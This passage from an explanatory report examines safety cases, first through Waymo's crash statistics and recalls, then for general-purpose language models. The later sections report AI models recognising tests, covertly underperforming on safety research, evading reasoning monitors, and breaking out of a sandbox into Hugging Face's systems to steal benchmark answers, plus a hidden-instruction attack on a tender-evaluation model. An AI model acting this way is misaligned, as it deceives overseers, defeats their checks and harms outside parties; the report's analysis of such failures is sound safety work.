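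| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate crashes: Waymo / expected for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 / 1,024 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 / 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 / 58 |

The counts in the last column follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. Readers can use them to judge how much chance could affect each result. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for crash rates with the exact Poisson method, a standard way to treat counts of rare events. By that method, three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. If the human benchmark is right, the reduction in serious crashes is between about 85% and 99%. The range for crashes with any injury is narrower, at 79% to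 85%.

Waymo's figures for December 2025 still imply three serious crashes, so the fleet drove another 100 million miles without adding one to the count. Human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance. The count may still rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and records a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time.

The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, and 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes made up almost half of all its injury crashes. In some of them, another driver runs into the taxi, which better software can only partly prevent.

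### Which drivers to compare with

The benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. A critic can reasonably ask whether a taxi company should have to do better than that. Waymo answers that comparing its taxis with the average shows how they change safety on today's streets, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The average is a sensible benchmark for a city that wants fewer injuries, but it is less useful to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a ride with a careful friend who has a new car.

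Another dispute concerns crashes that are not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to include them. Removing this correction would lower the benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 74%. The benchmark for serious injuries has no such correction. The adjustment for location doesn't account for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

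The choice of unit matters more. If two people each drive 100 miles and then crash into each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A taxi that drives 100 miles before hitting a car from outside its fleet has the same crash rate as each of them, but dividing human crashes by total human miles would make the taxi look twice as dangerous. Waymo avoids this error by counting crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, for both its taxis and human drivers.

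Raw crash counts can mislead in the same direction. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California by 19 November 2026. But Waymo has by far the largest fleet and must report even slight contact. In about 41% of its reported crashes (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year, while the rate per million miles fell.

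Waymo publishes its raw data, and several of its comparisons have passed peer review, but Waymo chose the methods, so an independent study by IIHS, the insurers' institute that tested pedestrian-braking systems, is valuable. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers had. Austin was the exception, where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Waymo had driven little in Austin by 2024.

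### Many injuries to count, few deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/p rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

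Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes much longer. The uncertainty in a count of n independent events is roughly 1.96/√n of the count, so the estimate would require about 96 deaths, which would take the fleet about 8.8 billion miles to record at the human death rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before releasing their cars.

Waymo has since driven almost 275 million miles, mostly to serve paying customers. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crash, the record would only support the claim that their death rate is at most 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the 2016 national average. With one death, that limit would rise to about 1.7. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths and serious injuries.

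Waymo would need roughly 5.5 billion miles without a death, about 20 times its total, to show a 95% reduction in deaths as directly as the present figures show one in serious crashes. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, because it includes rural roads and freeways. Injury crashes are easier to assess because they are much more common. Human drivers would have had more than a thousand over the same 271 million miles.

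If serious crashes are much rarer and just as likely to kill, deaths should have fallen in proportion. This inference is plausible for the streets in the comparison, but not for freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds and Waymo has published no such benchmark. The 271 million miles also span many versions of the software, so they don't all test the latest one.

### Failures the averages did not reveal

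Waymo does not treat its crash record as proof that the service is safe enough. It regards the record as a check on decisions it made earlier through its safety case. Since autumn 2025, several failures have defeated narrower claims that such a case needs:

| Failure | Claim it defeats | Discipline that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Cars drove off while school buses still had their stop arms out | The car keeps obeying traffic law after a software change | Systems engineering, by ranking two conflicting rules; verification, by repeating old tests |
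| A remote assistant gave a wrong answer about a school bus | Remote staff give the car correct information | Human-factors analysis |
| A car slowed for floodwater and then drove into it | The car stops for a hazard it has detected and cannot cross | Systems engineering |
| Cars entered closed freeway lanes again after a repair | The car stays out of closures, and the repair works | Validation on closures that engineers did not use to develop the repair |
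| A car moved off after losing sight of a police officer | An officer's instruction applies until the officer changes it | Systems engineering |

It is easy to name the right test after a failure, and Waymo may have run similar tests without publishing them. Its field monitoring, the last of the twelve criteria, found the first known school-bus case involving the faulty software. It is harder to say how Waymo could have known that its repairs would work.

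### School buses and a wrong "No"

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of what went wrong. The company had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released a version that predicted the behaviour of other road users differently. The new predictions made the two rules conflict:

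1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus.
2. The software then calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The car drove on to get out of the way, while the stop arm was still out.

Both rules made sense alone, and the older version had followed both. The weakness was in how they interacted. A requirement that the school-bus rule always comes first would have settled this, and Waymo's repair established that priority. After the change in prediction, repeating school-bus tests with long waits might also have exposed the fault, but a short test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed it.

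Monitoring found the first known school-bus violation on 22 September. Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related traffic citations, issued over seven weeks, and no collisions. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Injury statistics could not have revealed the fault because it had not injured anyone. The useful measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus.

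The violations continued after the update, and by late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 incidents in total (Education Week, 2026). One of them had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that stopped correctly for a bus on the morning of 12 January. Its software sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

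The investigation is still open, and the preliminary account doesn't explain why the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. The assistant may have had a poor view, misunderstood the question or answered too quickly, and each would need a different remedy. Waymo stresses that remote assistants do not drive, but here the car was already in a safe position and moved after a person gave it incorrect information.

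Human-factors specialists could test this part of the service directly by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the assistants' ordinary work, at a realistic rate and without telling them which scenes were tests. By the 3/p rule, supporting a claim of fewer than one wrong "No" in 1,000 school-bus scenes would take about 3,000 correct answers. A wrong "Yes" delays the taxi, but a wrong "No" can endanger a child, so a safer design might require a second assistant to confirm every "No".

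Districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo not to offer rides during school pick-up and drop-off times. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to. Such a pause would have meant fewer rides, but it would have narrowed the operational design domain until better evidence was available.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the repair had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations came after the repair. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than an absence of violations, because citations depend on cameras and police enforcement. The period also includes the summer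 holidays.

Another investigation concerns a collision near a school. In January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run out from between cars. It braked before the impact and she had minor injuries, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The relevant question is whether an attentive driver would have slowed earlier or avoided her, which the collision alone cannot show.

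### Floodwater on a fast road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio. Its software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with this weakness, which can lead to a loss of control.

The software detected the water but did not respond adequately, so more training images of water would not have solved the problem. Engineers needed to specify when slowing down is enough and when the car must stop, and then test that rule at the speeds cars travel on faster roads. Waymo told The Next Web (2026) that it had "identified an area of improvement" for flooded lanes on such roads.

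Waymo added restrictions the same day for times and places with a higher risk of flooding, while engineers worked on a permanent fix. This was proportionate because it removed much of the risk without waiting for new software. It also made the safety claim depend partly on weather forecasts and maps, which can miss a sudden flood. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

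### Closed lanes, and a repair that did not hold

Waymo's freeway problems began in Phoenix in April 2026, when its cars drove past closure signs into planned construction zones on six occasions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

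Waymo stopped freeway driving and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. The software update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down if they might have entered one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures. It began installing the update on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

The incursions resumed in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction zone south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

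On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended commercial freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the recent construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also called them "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

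The lack of injuries is only weak evidence of safety. The filings and reports describe at least 24 entries into closed lanes since April. Even if these were independent, they would only support the claim that fewer than about 12% of such entries hurt someone, and they were not independent because every car runs much the same software. When seven cars make the same mistake on one day, workers face the danger seven times, but engineers learn little more about the software than they would from one car.

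Human drivers don't share this weakness in the same way. A confusing row of cones may fool some of them, but a software fault can send every taxi that reaches the cones into the same lane. The crash averages also exclude freeways, so they can't show how safe the taxis are there. The DMV restricted Waymo on freeways, where the evidence was weakest, and left city streets open.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One addresses robotaxis driving into closed freeway lanes, a problem for which Waymo is still developing a repair. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a spokesperson who described the filings as "standard steps" in the company's safety approach.

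The other recall follows a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo stopped at an officer's signal, but passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. A requirement to remember the officer's signal would have addressed the hazard, and testers could have checked it by briefly blocking the car's view. Uber's software in Tempe also lost useful information when it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November, six months after the crash.

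### What regulators can demand

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law does not require them to have an approved safety case before they put a driverless car on the road. In 2021 Waymo proposed that regulation start with safety cases that manufacturers certify themselves. This would make companies set out their reasoning but would not by itself give an outsider the power to reject it.

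Once a manufacturer finds a safety defect, federal law requires it to notify NHTSA, even if it has already repaired every car. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes an earlier example, in which cars hit chains and gates and Waymo recalled their software months after replacing it. A recall of the whole fleet therefore doesn't mean that the cars are all still faulty.

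The notice must describe the defect and its remedy. After the flood recall, NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), also required eight quarterly reports and three annual ones. But the public recall filings contain little evidence that a repair works. In the school-bus recall, Waymo reported "successful validation" without giving the number of tests or their results. NHTSA can investigate a repair that seems to have failed, as it did with the school-bus repair a year later.

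United Nations vehicle rules, which many countries apply but the United States does not, require approval before sale. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping. It requires manufacturers to show an approval authority how they analysed hazards and how they manage safety throughout the system's life. In January 2026, a UN working party backed a broader draft for automated driving systems. The draft calls for a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring of vehicles in use.

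California's freeway order requires similar evidence from Waymo for a narrower claim. Before its cars can return to driverless freeway driving, the company must show the DMV that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. To support a claim of fewer than one incursion in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent closures without an incursion, including many that its engineers had not used in developing the repair. It is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, and these tests, like Uber's in Tempe, depend on the specialists watching the road.

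## General-purpose language models: safety arguments without a fixed use

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and writes software, or into an agent that operates a computer by itself. Waymo's engineers know that their taxis will meet closed lanes, so they can test how the cars respond. Developers of general-purpose language models have no comparable list of situations to test, because the same model may help a pupil with homework and a hospital with its accounts.

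### No boundary to test within

Systems engineers normally start from the intended use. They could limit the pedestrian brake to city streets and 45 mph, but a chatbot's operational design domain is whatever people type into it. A developer can forbid some uses in the terms of service, but people can still attempt them. Hazard analysis is also harder, because a model can cause harm while working as intended. For example, an accurate description of a weakness in a computer network helps one user repair it and another break in.

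These models also have no full specification to test against. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers train them on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover afterwards what the models can do.

Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that test scores can also change when testers switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions or rearrange the answers. Single-message tests miss problems that appear later in a conversation, since a model may handle the first message well but respond badly by the fifth.

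The testing needed grows quickly as the range of uses widens. If a team sorts use into 100 kinds of task, 20 languages and 5 conversation lengths, it has 10,000 combinations. By the 3/p rule, supporting a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 conversations for each combination, or about 300 million in total. Computers can run conversations much faster than a test-track team can reset a dummy, but someone has to judge the answers, and much open-ended work has no agreed right answer.

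An average failure rate is also less informative when users deliberately look for failures. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a safeguard. Testers who pick prompts at random need to try about three million to have a 95% chance of finding one that does. An attacker who finds such a prompt can use it every time and share it with others.

Validation requires a measure that matches what people need. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model would score well on a test that counts refusals but would not help a person in crisis.

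Human-factors specialists face a similarly wide range of users. A maker can train pilots to read PilotEye's empty display correctly, but nobody trains the public to use a chatbot. A programmer can run a model's code to see whether it works, while a patient asking about an unfamiliar illness may have no way to check the answer. Evidence that one group catches errors is therefore weak evidence that the other does.

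### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic nevertheless publishes a structured argument about its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, covers several kinds of catastrophic risk. The part closest to a safety case concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims or follows habits its developers did not intend. Its conclusion is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, and it rests on eight claims:

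| Claim, in short | Role in the argument |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Limits what a model could do without anyone noticing |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Covers faults that Anthropic has found |
| 3. Unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive is very unlikely | Covers hidden faults that affect behaviour in general |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that depends on context is low | Covers hidden faults that appear only in some situations |
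| 5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from the faults in claims 2 and 4 | Adds protection outside the model |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Applies that protection to a worse fault |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Does the work of assumption A1 in the brake's safety case, that the analysis found all credible hazards |
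| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Covers people who tamper with a model |

The evidence comes from more than testing. For claim 3, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, its work with adversarially designed training processes, how it trained these models, and an assessment of their behaviour. The safeguards in claims 5 and 6 include automated monitoring, reviews of code changes, classifiers that block actions, and sandboxes (isolated computing environments meant to keep an agent away from other systems).

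Anthropic also lists weaknesses in its own case, including evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that some models recognised tests and changed their behaviour, and that Anthropic thinks this may happen more often than its researchers can detect.

Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in ten has a severe hidden misalignment, and that the tests expose eight out of ten such models and never flag a sound one. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being misaligned. If misaligned models usually recognise the tests and behave well in them, so that the tests expose only two in ten, the chance after a pass is about 8%, only slightly below the 10% before testing.

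In October, METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models, published a review of the argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

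METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions. The review is still more informative than a simple endorsement because it assesses the conclusion separately from the reasons for it. If METR is right, the rating depends mostly on claim 1, and the claims about alignment and safeguards could not yet support it without claim 1.

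### How long a limit on capability lasts

A better detector makes the case for a pedestrian brake stronger. With an argument from limited capability, a better model makes the case weaker.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of attempting serious harm, a 1% chance of being able to do it covertly if it tries, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it is able. The risk is the product of these, 0.05%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to do it covertly, the risk rises fiftyfold to 2.5%, although nobody has weakened the training or the safeguards. To bring the risk back to 0.05%, the safeguards would have to fail 1% of the time instead of 50%, against a model that is probably better at evading them.

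Anthropic has raised its own rating of the risk from misaligned actions. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argued that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment, partly because of its "limited reliability on complex tasks". By August the rating had risen from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. It was still "low" in November for the more capable Mythos 5.2, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

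A claim that a model cannot do something may not hold for the next generation of models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done.

Tests can also become too easy. The same security commentary reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer show that an ability is below a given limit. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*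 (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A developer can set a test result at which such an argument expires. The limit has to leave room for progress between tests. If a model completes a hazardous task in 20% of attempts, the success rate doubles every three months, and the argument expires at 50%, the developer has about four months, or two if progress is twice as fast. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities may also change suddenly with scale, in which case any such forecast would overestimate the time left.

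### One task, two descriptions

A model's capability can depend on context, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

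OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work but did not find the exact cause. The company thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The model instead did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, when developers reward a model for successful results.

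Ordinary testing could easily miss a difference of this size. With 50 items under each framing, testers would expect about 8 successes under one and 5 under the other, a difference that could well be due to chance. A six-percentage-point gap only begins to stand out from chance with about 240 independent items under each framing, and a team would have to suspect that the framing mattered before it ran the comparison.

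The result weakens any inference in a safety case from one context to another. Someone who measured 16% and assumed that it applied to safety work would have overestimated the model by more than half. Underestimating a hazardous ability is more dangerous, and a low test score may reflect how testers presented the task. The experiment covers one model and one kind of work, so it does not show how common such gaps are. It also does not show that the model had a long-term plan. But developers increasingly use models for safety research, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic warned investors in October that subtle misbehaviour could compromise such work.

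### Safe AI and safe use of AI

If nobody can show that a model will behave well in every context, one answer is to stop relying on its good behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguish "safe AI", making the model itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI", building a system that stays safe when the model is wrong. They consider aligning opaque models intractable and favour the second.

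Bloomfield and Rushby start from how language models work. A model generates every answer instead of looking it up, so they call all of its output "hallucination". Training suppresses the harmful and useless kinds, but a vast number of rare defects remain, and more training will never remove them all. Engineers should therefore treat the model as an untrusted component and surround it with checks, as aviation's runtime fallback designs do. Bloomfield and Rushby want regulators to require external monitoring, diverse components, partitions and fail-safe mechanisms, and to judge the deployed system in its setting.

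Limiting a model's actions with conventional software works well for a narrow application. For example, a bank's chatbot might be able to move money only through a conventional program that allows at most $50 a day, and only to people the customer has already paid. Even if the model misunderstands a customer, the customer can lose at most $50 a day through the chatbot. Programmers can verify this limit with ordinary methods. Because the model contributes less to the risk, the bank needs less evidence about it under the 4+1 principles.

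Mathematics is an even better example. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in the field. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a conventional program check every step, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

Most open-ended work has no such checker. A model that writes a market analysis or redesigns a company's software can make mistakes that take an expert days to find. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correctness in such work is hard to specify or check, and that the checking will probably involve more AI. They want AI checkers that differ from the systems they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable, which is a demanding condition. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor, in some tests, at evading monitors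 that read its written reasoning. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's filing says that AI systems assigned to assess other models have also misbehaved.

Human reviewers cannot simply catch what the checker misses. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A checker that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others sends the reviewers about 1,009 alerts a day, nine of them for harmful actions. The checker misses the tenth harmful action, so the reviewers never see it. They spend nearly all their time on false alarms, which can make them complacent.

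Critics of the outside approach therefore argue that developers must also assure the model itself. The disagreement became public in the summer of 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. In *AI #178*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI presented this largely as a problem of infrastructure and safeguards. He thinks better sandboxes are worth having, but the real fault was the model's willingness to commit serious crimes to finish a trivial task. He expects models to hide such attempts more successfully as they improve.

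The incident supports part of each position. The agents escaped, so the claim that the sandbox would contain them was false, and stronger engineering could have stopped this particular attack. Their attempt to escape also disproved the claim that they would respect the purpose of the test, a fault that stronger containment does not correct. Anthropic's experience suggests that containment also fails for mundane reasons. During its cybersecurity tests, four models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems because a partner had misconfigured the tests, leaving the models connected to the internet when their instructions indicated that they were not.

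The two camps disagree less about practice than about principle. Mowshowitz accepts supervision and containment as layers of defence, and Bloomfield and Rushby call improvements inside the model "welcome and necessary". They differ over which layer can support the main safety claim. Safeguards outside the model can support it for the bank's chatbot, but there is no convincing evidence yet that either layer can for an agent that does research or writes its developer's own software. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that no available fix for cheating by models is reliable, because penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself. If he is right about alignment and Mowshowitz is right about containment, the main protection left is the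 models' limited capability, which fits METR's assessment of Anthropic's models.

### A judgement from October 2025

Bloomfield and Rushby also concentrated on systems much like today's partly because, in October 2025, they judged the threats from artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level ability across most tasks, to be "remote". They argued that current technology was a long way from real intelligence, that humanity's power comes more from cooperation and culture than from intelligence, and that defences against an AI takeover would have to lie outside the AI anyway. They thought the urgent danger was people using "fairly good" general systems only a little more powerful than those of 2025.

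Progress since then has made "remote" much harder to defend. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes frontier models as already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. It reports METR's estimate that AI development at Anthropic, measured by scores on well-specified tests, is now very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because the models help with it. Christiano expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research.

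The evidence is mixed. On a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, and Mother Jones considers OpenAI's published data richer than METR's because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Sceptics add that recent gains have depended on huge spending on computing, which may not continue, and that results on simulated tests can be hard to see in real work. These are good reasons to doubt a forecast for a particular year, but much weaker reasons to assume in a safety case that models will stay roughly as capable as they are.

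Limits on access, independent monitors and partitions are useful whether AI progress is fast or slow. Faster progress mainly changes how often engineers must check that those limits still hold, and how much work they can safely give to a component they do not trust.

### Reusable templates

Frequent changes make it laborious to write each safety case from scratch. Lee and colleagues propose templates that developers can fill in and revise. In these templates, claims can be about properties, constraints or capabilities. The arguments include direct demonstrations, comparisons with another system and reasoning about risk, and the evidence includes tests, expert judgement, formal proofs and data from actual use. One safety case can combine all of these.

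The templates come with four patterns for recurring problems. Lee and colleagues try out their approach on an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, the bids companies submit for public contracts. The illustrative uses in the last column do not come from their case study.

| Pattern | Problem | Possible use in evaluating tenders |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | Developers find abilities and faults only after training | Hide instructions in a bid telling the model to rank it first, and add every trick that works to the regular tests |
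| Marginal risk without ground truth | Nobody has an agreed right answer | Compare the model's disagreements with officials to the officials' disagreements with each other |
| Continuous evolution | The model changes while in use | Repeat the tests after each update, and suspend the affected claims until it passes |
| Threshold-based acceptance | Someone has to decide when the risk is too high | Return to manual evaluation when disagreements exceed a fixed limit |

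The comparison with officials shows both the use and the weakness of these patterns. Suppose two panels of officials choose different winners in 12 tenders out of 100, and the model and a panel differ in 10. This gives some support to the claim that the model is no worse than a second panel, although with so few tenders its true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Nobody has certified the officials' decisions as a standard, and if the officials and the model both favour large, familiar companies, the comparison will not reveal that bias.

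An update to the underlying model can invalidate a safety claim without anyone in the government office knowing. Lee and colleagues note that an outside supplier often maintains the model and may change it without notice. A pattern that calls for new tests after each update only works if the owner learns of the update, so the contract has to guarantee either notice or a fixed version.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) raises a more basic objection from safety engineering, that many existing safety case templates for the most capable models concentrate on the decision to deploy and pay too little attention to how developers designed and trained the model. Engineers judge an aircraft safe partly because of design decisions that reduced the risk from the start, not merely because the test aircraft did not crash. The paper criticises a template used to argue that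 a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, because it attaches test results directly to a claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks. The template leaves out the argument for why those results are enough, even though evaluation awareness or a change in framing could make them misleading.

Anthropic's report answers part of this criticism, since claim 3 draws on how the company trained its models, but a better structure cannot supply missing evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks auditing safety cases is premature. She thinks outside investigators should first produce much more concrete evidence and publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions.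 Claim 1 would be a good place to start. If outsiders could see which covert tasks Anthropic's models failed, how testers framed those tasks and how quickly the scores were rising, they could estimate how long the claim will remain true.

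## What the cases share, and how to join their evidence in one argument

The seven cases drew on very different evidence, but each also relied on people to play a part that engineers had rarely tested.

| Case | Main evidence | Weakest link | What varied | Assumption about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car | Road tests and operator training | Nobody checked whether operators kept watching | Where pedestrians crossed, and how the software labelled them | The operator watches the road and brakes in time |
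| ACAS Xu networks | Proofs about ranges of inputs; simulated encounters | The proofs covered single advisories, while collisions depend on a series of them | Speeds and positions of the two aircraft | Whoever controls the aircraft follows every advisory at once |
| SMIRK | A full safety case with simulated tests | The monitor rejected the road worker | Pedestrians' appearance | The driver brakes when SMIRK does not |
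| PilotEye | A development process worked out with regulators; tests on images | Key test data are confidential, and pilots' alertness is an assumption | Light, background and distance | The pilot looks out as carefully as before |
| Sepsis software | Past patient records; a simulated ward | Alerts often followed doctors' own suspicions | Patients, hospitals and definitions of sepsis | Staff still notice patients without an alert, and doctors reject dangerous doses |
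| Waymo | 271 million driverless miles; internal release criteria | Crash averages revealed little about rare situations | Software versions, roads and weather | Remote staff give the car correct information |
| Language models | Tests of abilities and behaviour; safeguards | The argument rests mostly on limits to the models' abilities | Tasks, users, wording and model versions | Users check answers, and reviewers catch harmful actions |

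Only the sepsis research measured how well people performed the role in the last column, and the doctors in that experiment had no time pressure.

Good average results also hid failures in particular situations, such as SMIRK missing the road worker, Waymo's school-bus violations and the encounters in which the ACAS Xu networks steered an aircraft into a collision.

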